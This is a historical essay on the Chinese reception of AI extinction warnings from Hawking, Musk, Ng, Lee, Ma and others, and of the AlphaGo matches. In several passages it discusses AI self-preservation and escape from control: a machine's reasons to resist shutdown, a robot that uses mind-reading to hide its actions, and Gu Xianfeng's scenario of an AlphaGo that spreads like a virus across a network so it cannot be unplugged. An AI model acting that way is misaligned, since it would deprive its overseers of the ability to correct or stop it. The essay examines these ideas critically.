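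The philosopher Zhao Tingyang gave a more political reply in an interview with *The Paper*, a Shanghai news site, which De Giorgi translates. He argued that AI cannot become a superintelligence beyond human control unless it can reflect on itself as a whole system. Until then, he thought, the danger comes from its owners. If the powerful few who control AI unite to crush the weak, the result is autocracy. If they fight each other for supremacy, they may destroy humanity. Zhao hoped they would cooperate for everyone's benefit. Unlike Yu, he makes safety depend on an ability that researchers could in principle look for in a machine. He doesn't explain why a system without that ability couldn't be hard to stop.

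### Bestsellers or arguments for policy

Perhaps these books show only that Chinese readers like to read about the future. *The Inevitable*, an optimistic book about technology by *Wired* co-founder Kevin Kelly, had comparable success in China the year before *Homo Deus*. Praise from Bill Gates, Mark Zuckerberg and Barack Obama helped to sell Harari's book. According to De Giorgi, the party-state newspaper *Global Times* reported that many Chinese readers took it for science fiction, and another journalist remarked that pessimism about the future sells. In July 2017, while *Homo Deus* was still selling strongly, the State Council published a plan to make China the world leader in AI by 2030, and nobody seems to have seen a conflict between the plan and the book. Mao and Shi-Kupfer found that even in posts on AI ethics, Chinese authors cited the novelist Isaac Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics"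 more often than any other set of principles.

The millions of copies Harari sold are poor evidence that millions of people feared extinction or wanted the government to do anything about it. Some readers used *Homo Deus* mainly to think about their own prospects. When Sichuan University's library recommended it in 2023, a business student wrote that the book, whether prophecy or fable, should prompt people to think and create, because more and more of them might join the "useless class". Harari kept his standing in China after 2022. In 2025 he warned about AI at Peking University and at a technology conference in Shanghai. The Shanghai government's *AI requires compassion, not just speed, historian warns* (2025) reported that he asked the conference audience to judge progress by cooperation and compassion.

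The reading fits Bostrom and Russell much less well. Both wrote to persuade people that researchers must solve a technical problem before anyone builds a superintelligence, and Chinese scientists treated their work as being about that problem. Huang Tiejun and colleagues used Bostrom's book in a 2021 paper on the risks of general AI, the same year as the endorsements of Russell. Huang and Zhang ran a leading laboratory and had no need to recommend a book that presented their own field as a threat to humanity. Bostrom and Russell had a small readership compared with Harari's, partly by design. gpcn thought it wise to avoid broad outreach in China that might garble the ideas, and hoped for further, more careful translations.

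## Stephen Hawking's warnings and the Chinese reaction

The claim that AI could wipe out the human race probably reached its largest Chinese audience through the British physicist Stephen Hawking. Bostrom had few Chinese readers, and Harari, who had millions, wrote less bluntly about people gradually handing their decisions to machines.

Hawking was already famous in China. According to Niu (2016) in *Stephen Hawking debuts on Weibo with a big bang*, his *A Brief History of Time* arrived there in the late 1980s and made him a household name to a degree rare for a scientist. Crowds met him on each visit described in The China Project's *Stephen Hawking’s three trips to China* (2018). Matthews (2016) recalls in *Stephen Hawking joins Weibo and gains millions of followers* that at a 2006 talk, the audience rushed forward with their phones and one man in the fifth row watched him through binoculars.

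### The first reports, 2014

In June 2014 Hawking told the American comedy programme *Last Week Tonight* that AI could become a real danger in the not too distant future. When the host asked why people shouldn't be excited about fighting robots, Hawking replied that the people would lose. Within days Liu Xiaoying (刘晓莹, 2014), a reporter for the government's *Science and Technology Daily*, asked two Chinese roboticists about his warning.

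Wu Xinyu, of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Shenzhen, thought that machines would not surpass people in the short term. He said computers calculate faster, but nobody understands how human creativity and imagination arise, so nobody can build them into a robot. Zhao Shuying, who ran an institute for AI and robotics at Northeastern University, disagreed and would have given the same answer as Hawking. She said robots already went where people couldn't, such as the deep sea, and could build more robots on a production line. She expected machines to match overall human intelligence before very long, and said she dared to say what AI could do but not what it couldn't. Both discussed what machines would be able to do, but not whether people could still correct or stop them.

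The better-known warning came that December, when the BBC asked Hawking about an upgrade to the system he used to speak. The next day, China Daily's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* (2014) appeared as a bilingual report on the English-language state newspaper's website. Its Chinese headline was 霍金:人工智能或使人类灭亡 ("Hawking: AI may make humanity extinct"). The translator rendered "full artificial intelligence" as 人工智能的全盛时代, roughly "the heyday of AI", so a Chinese reader might have thought that Hawking feared a boom in the industry. The translation clearly conveyed the rest of his warning, that AI would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate and supersede humans, who were held back by slow evolution. The report also quoted Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot and expected people to stay in charge for a decently long time. A day later, China Daily's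 *Artificial intelligence 'could end human race'* (2014), a story by the French agency AFP, ran among the newspaper's top news and compared the scenario to the *Terminator* films.

### Nearly five million followers

Hawking joined Weibo on 12 April 2016 with a greeting in English and Chinese. He had more than 1.3 million followers after eight hours, according to China Daily's *Stephen Hawking's Weibo attracts 1.3 million followers in 8 hours* (2016), and almost 2 million within a day, according to Niu. By then users had forwarded his first post almost 325,000 times. He had nearly five million followers when he died in March 2018 (*'Uncle Hawking' draws nearly half-billion clicks from mourning Chinese*, 2018). His team ran the account with a Hollywood marketing company, and he initialled the posts he wrote himself.

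These followers should not be counted as an audience for his views on AI. CGTN's *Stephen Hawking*, an article by the state broadcaster's international arm, describes posts on cosmic phenomena, good wishes for students taking the college entrance exam, and a reply to a boy-band singer who had asked how civilisation could survive. His warnings about AI reached Chinese readers mainly through other people's accounts. In October 2016, for example, the WeChat account Big Data Digest (大数据文摘) translated his speech at the opening of a Cambridge research centre on the future of intelligence, under a title saying that AI might make or end human civilisation.

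### The lecture in Beijing

On 27 April 2017 Hawking opened the Global Mobile Internet Conference (GMIC) in Beijing by video. The founder and the chief executive of the organising company had gone to Britain early that month to talk with him, according to *GMIC北京2017霍金教授演讲* (2017), and he had made the video specially for the event. Thousands of people from China's technology industry attend the conference, as the South China Morning Post's *Stephen Hawking’s question to China* (2017) reports, so Hawking was warning people who might help to build the technology he feared.

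Hawking started from the claim that a computer can in principle do whatever a biological brain can, and so can in principle do more. He repeated his BBC warning about self-redesign almost word for word, then added that AI "could develop a will of its own" that conflicts with ours. This last point was open to the objection about consciousness that Yu Hai raised against Harari that July. Later in the lecture, Hawking gave a better version of the argument, which doesn't require a conscious machine. He described the long-term danger as the rise of superintelligences that do not act as humans wish, and said that existing tools for steering AI, such as reinforcement learning (training a system by reward) and simple utility functions (formulas that score outcomes), were inadequate to prevent it.

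Hawking also spoke about other dangers. His example of how AI might end the human race was people using powerful autonomous weapons against each other. He then turned to the world's 14,000 or so nuclear weapons and the famine that would follow a nuclear winter, and apologised for perhaps having frightened everybody. He asked his listeners to support international treaties and letters to governments. He also recalled the open letter he and Elon Musk had signed in 2015, meant to get AI researchers and developers to pay more attention to safety. He ended more warmly, calling his listeners the pioneers and wishing them well.

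The Chinese translators kept the force of Hawking's warning and made it stronger in two places. Hawking said that AI might "conceivably" destroy us, which they translated as 很可能, "quite likely". He also suggested that everybody stop for a moment and direct research not only at making AI more capable but also at maximising its benefit to society. In the Chinese version, researchers should pause and shift their focus from capability to social benefit. Both changes look like mistakes, but nobody replaced them with more cautious wording.

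China News Service, a state news agency, published the transcript in both languages. The organisers posted it on their WeChat account, and The Intellectual (知识分子), a science outlet founded by three scholars, republished it with their permission on 5 May. The Intellectual's blog on the site of the business magazine *Caixin* and the games section of the portal China.com also carried it. The number of readers is unknown.

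### Eight questions

The film ended with Hawking's answers to questions from Chinese scientists, investors and internet users.

| Who asked | Question | Hawking's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kai-Fu Lee, investor and computer scientist | How can we restrain internet giants that profit from users' data? | Ban the use of personal information; quantum encryption would help, but the security services would object |
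| Fu Sheng, head of Cheetah Mobile | Is the soul a quantum form, or something in a higher dimension? | The soul is a Christian idea, tied to an afterlife that is a fairy story |
| Zhang Yaqin, president of Baidu | What comes after data and AI as a way of understanding the universe? | A quantum theory that includes gravity |
| Zhang Shoucheng, Stanford physicist | Which human achievements would you describe to aliens? | Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Fermat's last theorem |
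| The interviewer | Which three books should technology leaders read? | They should write books instead |
| A Weibo user | What should we always do, and never do? | Try to understand as much as we can, and never give up |
| A Weibo user | What will drive the next revolution? | Computer science, including AI, but we must control it |
| Hu Haiquan, musician and investor | Could a disaster from within drive humanity extinct? | Yes: overpopulation, disease, war, famine, climate change and lack of water |

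Nobody asked how an AI might escape control. Lee came closest, but he said people were harder to restrain than AI and asked about companies. Even Hawking left AI off his list when Hu asked directly about extinction. The questions are weak evidence of indifference, though, because Hawking's answers were part of the recording, so the questioners had presumably not heard the lecture.

### What AI researchers replied

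Lee answered Hawking at the same conference. He accepted that AI might one day destroy humanity but thought this was still far off, given the state of the technology. CGTN's *Will AI really lead to human extinction, as Hawking suggested at GMIC?* (2017) reports that he wanted people to think first about the wealth AI would create, misconduct by companies with the best data, what people would do if machines took half of all jobs, and what AI developers should aim for. Others might have conceded less to Hawking. A month earlier, a panel at the Boao Forum, a conference of political and business leaders on the island of Hainan, had concluded that AI was unlikely to acquire self-awareness or emotions, according to the Boao Forum's *2045 请回答* (2017).

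The harshest reply came from Song-Chun Zhu (朱松纯), then a professor of statistics and computer science at UCLA and a prize-winning researcher in computer vision. In the autumn of 2017 he published 浅谈人工智能 ("A Brief Discussion of Artificial Intelligence"), an essay of about 40,000 characters. It grew out of a talk in Beijing on 24 September that *UCLA朱松纯:A Cognitive Architecture for Human-Machine Teaming* (马上科普尚尚, 2020) announces under his name. The English version (Zhu, in *AI*) also carries his name.

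Zhu wrote that friends and relatives had kept sending him sensational headlines since he started using WeChat the year before. He said the media regularly brought out a physics PhD who had worked on black holes in the 1970s and never studied AI, and had him predict the end of humanity. Zhu doesn't name Hawking, but the description hardly fits anyone else. The English version omits the remark.

Zhu was just as annoyed by flattery. One report had called a visiting American professor the founding father of AI, although the professor was born at about the time the field began. Zhu had also heard two radio presenters say that a pair of computers at Facebook had invented their own language and begun turning into a superintelligence within seconds, until a programmer pulled the plug. He compared all this to a party game in which players pass on a message, distorting it a little more each time, until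 it comes back and frightens the people who started it.

Zhu's technical case was that the machines of 2017 had no common sense about the physical or social world. He compared them to parrots, which repeat phrases without knowing what the phrases refer to. He thought AI should instead imitate a wild crow in Japan that had worked out, without any training, that cars would crack its nuts and that it could safely collect them from a pedestrian crossing when the traffic stopped. Researchers have since achieved far more than he expected with the parrot's method of training on huge amounts of data.

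### Does it matter that Hawking was a physicist?

Zhu was right about Hawking's training, but this counts against only part of the warning. As a computer vision researcher, Zhu knew much more than Hawking about what machines could do in 2017 and how hard the next steps were, so Hawking's "not too distant future" deserved little weight. The claim that a machine could match a brain, however, is partly about physics, and Zhu agreed with it. He pointed out that a crow's brain is less than one percent the size of a human's and runs on 0.1 to 0.2 watts, which he took as proof that a solution exists. The English version includes the line "we are close to our goal".

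Skill in teaching machines to recognise objects gives no special authority on the remaining question, that of control. Hawking had not thought up the problem alone, either. He wrote a May 2014 article on AI in *The Independent* with Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a well-known AI textbook, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. Russell and Bostrom sat with him on the advisory board of the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with threats to humanity's existence, according to the University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015). Giving Hawking's opinion no weight does not affect Russell's argument. William Wang had made a similar mistake in 2015, when he focused mostly on Kurzweil's credentials.

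Zhu's complaint is fairer as a criticism of the press. China Daily introduced Hawking as one of Britain's pre-eminent scientists, which was true but did not show whether he knew the subject. Readers who couldn't judge the argument could rely only on his fame. Newspapers could have quoted Russell instead.

Later in his essay, Zhu addresses the fear that robots might endanger human survival. He once told a meeting of American defence researchers that the ancient Chinese had already solved the problem. He reads the character 德 (virtue) as a crossroads, ten eyes and a heart, meaning that a person makes a choice inwardly while others look on and judge. A robot should likewise predict how people would react to an action and go ahead only if they would approve. This addresses the problem of goals that leave out what people care about, but it requires the robot to care about approval as well as predict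 it. Zhu's examples of animals that can read other minds include a bird that won't hide its food while another is watching and an otter that conceals a fish from a fox. A robot with this skill could likewise use it to hide its actions from people.

### Why Hawking could say it in Beijing

Hawking had advantages that few Chinese authors had. The organisers gained a world-famous opening speaker, and state media had praised him for years for overcoming his disability. After his death, *People's Daily* told its 56.5 million Weibo followers to reflect on his words about science and life, according to Oman Observer's *Hawking’s death triggers emotional goodbyes and tributes in China*. His requests were also easy to accept, because he wanted more research, treaties and careful engineers, and he blamed no government or company in China. He gave no date for his prediction and did not call for protests,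 so his warnings had little in common with the posts that King and colleagues found censors removing.

The Chinese transcript kept Hawking's more sensitive remarks, including his short-term worry about AI's growing ability to interpret large sets of surveillance data and the line about the security services objecting to encryption. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* (2014) included a remark about not sacrificing freedom and privacy that China Daily's bilingual version left out. This may have been caution, but that version was a short text for people learning English, and it also left out his comments on his computer-generated voice.

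The full lecture is still available on The Intellectual's site, and the coverage mentions no cuts, removal or penalties, so it falls in the tolerated grade. It doesn't reach the promoted grade, even though China News Service, a state agency, published the full transcript. The agency's headline asked whether AI was a blessing or a curse, and CGTN followed Hawking's warning with Lee's reassurance. The official tributes in 2018 honoured the man and his physics.

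Hawking's case reveals less about what an ordinary Chinese writer could risk saying. Punishing a beloved foreign guest would have embarrassed his hosts, and a local author with the same message had no such protection. Some Chinese scholars did still argue in their own names that AI could endanger humanity. The roboticist Zhao Shuying is a better example than Hawking because she worked at a Chinese university and agreed with him in a government newspaper in 2014.

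## Elon Musk and the Chinese technology executives who disagreed

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, gave Chinese audiences much the same warning as Hawking, but he came in person and shared the stage with the heads of companies building AI.

### Boao, March 2015

On 29 March 2015 Robin Li, head of the search company Baidu, interviewed Musk and Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates at the Boao Forum, where Xi Jinping had given the opening speech the day before. Musk compared AI with nuclear research: "Releasing the energy is easy; containing that energy safely is very difficult." He wanted researchers to put "vastly more effort" into safety than into advancing AI, because a failure could be as bad as a nuclear meltdown. Gates said he took the risk just as seriously and recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, according to *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artifical Intelligence*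 (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

33rd Square's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk Discuss Superintelligence and More* (2015) quotes Gates at length on why he was also worried. He argued that evolution has given people a general method of turning experience into knowledge, but the brain it runs on is a slow computer with little memory. People can pass on what they know only by talking, and every new person starts from nothing. A machine with the same method would have none of these limits and could read the whole internet. Gates thought it would be superhuman almost as soon as it worked, so nobody might notice it passing the human level. Tegmark (2015), in *Gates & Musk discuss AI*, adds his remark about people who dismiss the concern, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?" Later language models did learn from the internet, as Gates expected,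 but he was probably wrong about the speed, since they spent years below human level at most tasks.

Chinese state media reported the warning the same day, but not clearly. *Tech tycoons' take on innovation in BFA* (Liu, 2015), an English-language article for *China Daily*, quotes Musk as saying that AI might "even bring disaster" but omits his comparison between spending on safety and spending on progress. On the next page, China Daily (2015) names Bostrom's book, then credits Musk with a version of Gates's argument about learning that is too muddled for most readers to follow.

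Li's role was to ask questions, and neither CSER nor 33rd Square quotes any opinion of his. Other Chinese executives gave their opinions at the next year's forum, shortly after AlphaGo's victory, in a debate chaired by an anchor from the state broadcaster CCTV. Four of the six panellists expected AI to beat human intelligence by 2045 or sooner, according to the Boao Forum for Asia's *Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Wang Xiaochuan of the search company Sogou and Hon Hsiao-Wuen of Microsoft disagreed. The other four were Liu Qingfeng of the speech-recognition company iFlytek, Yuan Hui of the chatbot company Xiaoi, the investor Ren Quan and the American researcher Ben Goertzel. When the debate turned to whether AI might one day rule people, some panellists insisted that everything must stay under human control, while others thought AI might keep order and protect people from disasters.

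None of them seems to have been alarmed, and the mood soon cooled. In March 2017 Wang, Yuan and Goertzel were on another Boao panel, this time with Baidu's president, Zhang Yaqin. One of the main points in the forum's summary was that AI replacing humans existed only in science fiction films.

### Baidu's chief scientist and Kai-Fu Lee

The best-known dismissal of superintelligence risk from a Chinese company was Andrew Ng's. He had taught at Stanford and helped create Google's deep learning project before becoming Baidu's chief scientist and setting up its AI laboratory in California.

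| Date | Speaker | What he said |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Andrew Ng, Baidu | "I don't see any path for the software we write to turn evil" |
| March 2016 | Andrew Ng, Baidu | "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" |
| June 2017 | Kai-Fu Lee, Sinovation Ventures | Machines that surpass or control people "may not arise for hundreds of years, if ever" |
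| August 2019 | Jack Ma, Alibaba | "I don't think artificial intelligence is a threat" |
| May 2023 | Robin Li, Baidu | Humanity's greatest danger is stagnation, not the uncertainty of innovation (a newspaper's paraphrase) |

Ng gave his reasons in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview that Siegel (2015) reposted on 27 February 2015. He said translation programs had been trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, yet translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. Ng inferred that the brain learns in a very different way and that human-level AI would need new algorithms. He accepted that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he didn't know how to work productively on a problem so far off.

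Ng worried mainly about jobs. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported that he expected AI to start replacing workers within a couple of years and that he suggested governments might pay people to study. He didn't mind others forming committees on killer robots, but he didn't want to sit on one. In March 2017 he complained to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that talk of evil AI was being used to whitewash job losses. Fortune China (2016) translated *Baidu's chief scientist explains why computers won't take over the world*, an interview with Ng that Harris (2015) had published five months earlier. The introduction to the translation called fears of an AI catastrophe unrealistic (不实际).

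Kai-Fu Lee told the GMIC conference in April 2017 that AI might one day destroy humanity. Two months later he was more dismissive in a *New York Times* column, *The Real Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, writing that there was "no known path" from the best existing programs to general AI. He expected them instead to wipe out jobs on a large scale, including those of bank tellers, factory workers and some radiologists, while the profits went to a few companies. He argued that governments would have to tax those companies heavily and pay displaced workers to retrain or to do "service jobs of love", such as accompanying an old person to the doctor.

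Lee called the effect on countries other than the United States and China perhaps the most consequential challenge. He argued that companies with more data make better products, which bring them more data, so most of the money would go to those two countries. Countries without AI companies to tax would have to depend economically on whichever of the two supplied their software.

That July *科技导报*, the journal that had published the 2016 commentary on the singularity, presented Lee's column alongside the warnings of Hawking and Musk. It quoted Lee as saying that AI technology does not entirely bend to human will. The English column has nothing as ominous; it says that AI will change the world "not always for the better". The journal itself leaned towards reassurance, quoting Deng Zhidong of Tsinghua University, who thought strong AI was still far away, and two researchers from the Chinese Academy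 of Sciences who had told *People's Daily* that AI was a tool and that people would still have work.

### Shanghai, August 2019

Musk and Jack Ma, the co-founder of the online retailer Alibaba, debated for 45 minutes at the World AI Conference on 29 August 2019. The Shanghai government holds the conference with national ministries, and NextShark's *Elon Musk Faces Off With Jack Ma in Debate*, citing the BBC, links the conference to the State Council's 2030 goal for AI. According to CGTN (2019), Chinese media and internet users called the debate the "clash between the two Mas" because Musk's name in Chinese is Masike.

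*Musk, Ma differ on status of computers vs humans*, by Boreham and Ding in the Shanghai outlet Shine, records Musk's argument that people wrongly picture AI as a smart human. Like Urban, he compared humanity with chimpanzees. He measured progress by how much freedom a problem leaves the player. Computers had solved draughts, then mastered chess and then Go, and reality is the problem with the most freedom. He said human speech would sound like whale song to a computer. He proposed connecting brains to computers, which his company Neuralink was trying to do, because otherwise "we will be left behind".

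Ma replied that he was "not a tech guy". He expected machines to become much cleverer than people, but said that cleverness comes from knowledge, while being smart comes from experience. "Computer have chips, man have the heart," he said, and wisdom comes from the heart. He thought it impossible for machines to control people, because humans had never made anything smarter than themselves and couldn't even make a mosquito. When Musk said time was short, Ma said he never worried about problems he couldn't solve and left them to other people.

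Musk pointed out that Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997 and that AlphaZero had since beaten AlphaGo by 100 games to nil. Ma joked that playing Go against a computer was as silly as racing a car, but a car doesn't choose where to go. Musk, however, never explained why a more intelligent machine would harm people. The closest he came to saying what might happen was "I hope they're nice." An audience that hadn't read Bostrom would have learned nothing about badly chosen goals or a machine's reasons to resist being switched off.

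This may be why the debate did not harm Ma. A commentary on BNN Bloomberg judged him more reasonable than "the erratic Musk", who kept trailing off. Boreham and Ding presented the two evenly, and Caixin's *When Elon Met Jack* (2019) ran a Bloomberg report with "the End of Civilization" in its headline. New China TV, which the state news agency Xinhua aims mainly at viewers abroad, released the video. getAbstract's *Jack Ma and Elon Musk Hold Debate in Shanghai* (2019) summarised it for business readers.

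### How well the arguments hold up

Ng and Lee put general AI hundreds of years away, much later than many of their colleagues expected. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) describes a survey in which the most cited living AI scientists strongly expected a machine able to do most human jobs within this century, though they thought the date very hard to predict. Later progress has made the two men's estimate look even less likely. Ng's example, translation, has dated as badly as William Wang's examples from the same year. Ng was partly right that progress would take new ideas, since the network design behind ChatGPT dates from 2017, but that idea took only two years to arrive. A text from Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, which Zhang Yaqin has led since he left Baidu, calls ChatGPT the first system to pass the Turing test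 (holding a conversation that people can't tell from a human's). It puts true general AI perhaps ten or twenty years away, and its list of current trends includes models that plan their own tasks, write code and produce their own next version.

Even a correct estimate would not have settled the disagreement. Settlers on Mars would see overcrowding develop over decades and could respond to it. If Gates was even partly right about speed, people might have much less warning of a machine they couldn't control. Musk used the example of nuclear energy to argue that engineers should design the containment first. Ng fairly replied that nobody in 2015 could design containment for a system whose workings nobody knew. That is a reason to doubt that early research would achieve much, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary.

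Ma's claim about the heart fails for the same reason as Yu Hai's objection to Harari. Wang Xiaochuan and Hon made a better version of it in 2016, saying that people will always set a program's objectives and rules, however well it calculates. But the argument about superintelligence begins with people setting an objective badly. Ng didn't accept the claim, often made alongside Ma's, that machines can never be creative. He told Splinter that there was too much mysticism about creativity.

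Robin Li argued in Tianjin on 18 May 2023 that stagnation is the greater danger, according to China Daily's *Baidu CEO* (2023). This was a few weeks after the leadership's first cue on extreme risk. His argument has some force, because slower progress would leave diseases uncured and people poor. But extinction would be worse, because it is permanent and a country can recover from a slow decade. There is also little sign that fear was holding back investment in the years before he spoke. Lee's column lists iFlytek, Megvii and SenseTime as Chinese companies that had already become industry leaders.

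The point about jobs doesn't rebut Musk, since AI could take people's work first and escape their control later. Ng and Lee could reasonably say that unemployment was nearer and that governments could act on it. The executives also disagreed about jobs. Ma told Musk that people should work three days a week, four hours a day, and that there would be enough jobs anyway, while Li said in 2023 that large AI models would create new ones. Chinese academics had other priorities. In *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, Junhua Zhu (2022) reviewed 262 Chinese journal articles and counted 88 references to threats to human agency, a broad heading that includes the singularity, and 41 to unemployment.

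### Why they agreed about Musk

Financial interest is the obvious explanation for why the executives agreed that Musk was wrong, but it fits Lee poorly. Ng said that deep learning already brought Baidu huge revenue through better search and advertising. Li told an audience at Cambridge that AI would disrupt every industry, in a speech that NetEase's *Li Yanhong* reproduces under his Chinese name. Ma joked that AI stood for "Alibaba Intelligence". Lee disclosed in his column that his firm had invested in an AI loan company of the kind he was describing, but he also told *New York Times* readers that AI will cause mass unemployment and that governments should tax its makers heavily, which a man protecting his investments would hardly do. Musk and Gates had interests too. Musk was promoting the idea of Neuralink while he warned about AI. By March 2023, when Microsoft was investing billions in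 OpenAI, Gates was saying "there's no threat", according to Mollman (2023), *Elon Musk says A.I. is 'quite dangerous technology'*.

Technical judgement better explains the views of Ng and Lee, who were both trained AI researchers. Like many American experts, they saw no route from programs that could do one narrow thing to general ability. The New York Times (2018) described a similar feud between Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose head of AI research at Facebook, Yann LeCun, also thought the fears were overblown. This explanation doesn't apply to Ma, who said he had no expertise.

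Political caution is the explanation that fits the evidence worst. Ng was speaking English to American reporters. He and Lee had both made their case before the State Council published its AI plan in July 2017, so they weren't repeating the plan. A cautious man would also have avoided Lee's prediction that poor countries would live on Chinese or American welfare. Ma did get into trouble, but for criticising China's financial regulators in a speech in October 2020. Within two weeks the authorities had halted the stock market listing of Alibaba's affiliate Ant. Caution may still help explain why none of the executives is on record saying that the state itself might build a dangerous AI.

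### Official stages and the regulator's magazine

Both of Musk's appearances belong in the tolerated grade, and they are stronger evidence than an essay on Zhihu because officials in Boao and Shanghai could easily have kept the subject off the programme. The same was true in Dalian in September 2015, when the World Economic Forum's *What If* (2015) session covered what would happen if machine intelligence advanced beyond its creators' control, with interpretation into Mandarin. Musk didn't explicitly predict extinction in Boao or Shanghai. At Boao he spoke of catastrophe. In Shanghai he called humanity a "biological bootloader" for superintelligence, meaning the small piece of code that starts a computer and then has no further use, but added that he wasn't preaching doom and gloom.

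In 2022 Musk wrote an article for *China Cyberspace*, the magazine of the regulator that oversees internet censorship. Gordon (2022), in *Elon Musk wrote an op-ed for China's internet regulator*, notes that he was the first foreigner to write for it. "As technology accelerates, it may one day surpass human understanding and control," Musk wrote, in the translation that Fox Business quotes in *Elon Musk pitches 'like-minded Chinese partners' on technological vision for the future*. He added that the future would be bright so long as people were not complacent.

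The regulator had reasons unrelated to AI risk to want the article. Tesla had a large factory in Shanghai, and Musk praised Chinese energy companies when many other Western executives were playing down their ties with China. Analysts told the *South China Morning Post* that the article was a public relations coup for him. Ma Si (2022), in *Elon Musk envisions ties with China partners*, presented it to *China Daily* readers as a call for cooperation. The censors' editors kept the sentence about losing control, which took up one line in three pages about batteries, household robots and Mars.

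## AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017

Tens of millions of people in China watched the program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go in March 2016, and the Chinese champion Ke Jie lost to it in May 2017. Both matches started arguments about machines overtaking people. The second also led to a censorship order, so it is the obvious place to look for limits on such discussion.

### The game and the program

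In Go (围棋), two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 361-point board, and whoever surrounds more territory wins. People in China have played it since at least the sixth century BCE. Under the Tang dynasty it was one of the four accomplishments of a Confucian scholar, along with painting, calligraphy and the zither. The World of Chinese's *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (2017) describes how Go later became a matter of patriotism because Japan dominated the game for much of the twentieth century. The foreign minister Chen Yi said in 1959 that Go develops when the country rises and declines when the country does. In the 1980s Nie Weiping won 11 games in a row against Japan's best players, and a "Go fever" followed.

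Go was also the last famous board game in which people still beat computers. Each of the board's 361 points can be black, white or empty, which gives about 3^361, or 10^172, arrangements, too many for any computer to check. Zhou Zhihua, a computer scientist at Nanjing University, compared this number with the roughly 10^80 elementary particles in the universe in an interview with Zhu Shiqi (朱诗琦, 2016) for the news site Phoenix.

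DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014, developed AlphaGo. Its engineers trained neural networks on human games to pick out promising moves and estimate who was winning, then improved the networks using the results of games the program played against itself. During a match, AlphaGo explored possible continuations, concentrating on those the networks rated highly, and chose the move with the best chance of winning, regardless of the margin.

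### March 2016

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who held 18 world titles, by four games to one. Raymond Zhou wrote in a China Daily column (2016) that all the major Chinese platforms streamed the match live with commentary. He wrote that science graduates mostly backed AlphaGo, while Go specialists backed Lee.

The only firm audience figures come from Google, the organiser. It says that tens of millions watched live in China and that a Weibo hashtag about the match drew 200 million page views, which include repeat views by the same person. McDonald, of the Associated Press, later reported a more exact figure from Google of 60 million Chinese viewers. The World of Chinese gives a figure of 280 million live viewers but cites no source. Even Google's lower figure is far larger than the Chinese print run of Harari's books.

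China Daily's *After Go victory, challenges given to 'AlphaMahjong'* (2016) reports that some viewers asked why AlphaGo's opponent, Lee Sedol, had not come from China, where Go was invented. After Lee's third defeat, Weibo users demanded that AlphaGo try mahjong, where a player can read the others' faces. Others made fun of the censors. South China Morning Post's *Google’s AlphaGo might have bested the world Go champ* quotes a user who said that AlphaGo would lose in China because it couldn't connect to Google's server. Another said that the most capable AI developers were at Sina, Weibo's owner, whose programs delete posts automatically.

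Ke Jie, then 18 and ranked first in the world, wrote, "Even though AlphaGo defeated Lee, it can't defeat me," and his Weibo following grew from 18,000 to 420,000 in less than a week. Xinmin Weekly (2026) names this boast as one reason his own match against AlphaGo became a sensation a year later.

Some readers who commented on Zhu Shiqi's article expressed fear. According to its headline, scientists thought it normal for robots to surpass people, and one reader asked whether it would also be normal when a robot killed you. Another wrote that building robot opponents was no blessing for humanity. The first comment listed was a joke that beating the machine was easy because you could pull the plug, and someone replied that a hammer would be more thorough.

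The scientists in the article were Zhou Zhihua and William Wang, who had attacked Urban's essay the year before. Both rejected the AI threat theory and had expected Lee to win at least four of the five games. Zhou had doubted that AlphaGo could improve much by playing itself. He said that two children who are weak amateurs won't become strong ones by playing only each other, even at ten million games a day. He also argued that AI research could not produce a threat because it is a science whose practitioners know the upper limits of what they build, just as aircraft engineers know that a plane will never hatch chicks with a real bird.

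AlphaGo's victory undermined this argument, which depended on experts knowing a system's limits in advance. Zhou had misjudged AlphaGo's limits, although he had acknowledged that Google might be hiding something and expected machines to win at Go eventually. The version that played in 2017 learned almost entirely from games against itself.

### A monster nobody can unplug

In a column for the government-run *China Daily*, Cai Fanghua called the prospect of rapid progress "excitingly fearful" and described a nightmare in which an AlphaGo butler arranges every detail of its owner's life without the owner's knowledge. In the science journal *科技导报*, Zhu Yehua (祝叶华) wrote that AlphaGo's match had brought the AI threat theory back to public attention. Her survey of opinion included He Wanqing, a council member of the China Computer Federation, who agreed with the theory but thought the danger would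 come from people's cooperation and inaction.

The same issue carried the commentary 奇点降临, which proposed the testable definition of the singularity. Gu Xianfeng, who wrote it, taught computer science at Stony Brook University in New York and held a visiting post at Tsinghua. He wrote that Lee's defeat had left him with an inexplicable dread, and he tried to answer the joke about the plug.

Gu first redefined the self. If a sealed box protects itself and resists harm, he argued, an observer may as well say that it has a self. By this test, viruses have a self, and so do computer viruses, which copy themselves whenever they can. He then pointed to Bitcoin, which no government can delete because its records are spread over a network. Gu imagined AlphaGo with a virus's drive to survive, hidden in a network of that kind. To destroy it, every government and organisation in the world would have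 to shut down the network and wipe the disks at the same time. He considered such a monster technically feasible and wondered whether a few evil scientists, a terrorist organisation, or a giant such as Google or Baidu would build it.

The scenario has two gaps. AlphaGo could only play Go, so combining it with a virus would add nothing but skill at Go. Bitcoin also survives because many people choose to run it, and few would knowingly do the same for a monster. Gu's self-test is more useful, since it removes consciousness from the question a year before Yu Hai relied on it against Harari. But Gu still thought somebody would have to add the drive to survive, whereas in the argument about superintelligence almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid being switched off. Even so, a Chinese official journal had published a scenario of uncontrollable AI that named a leading Chinese company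 as a possible culprit, and the article is still in the journal's online archive.

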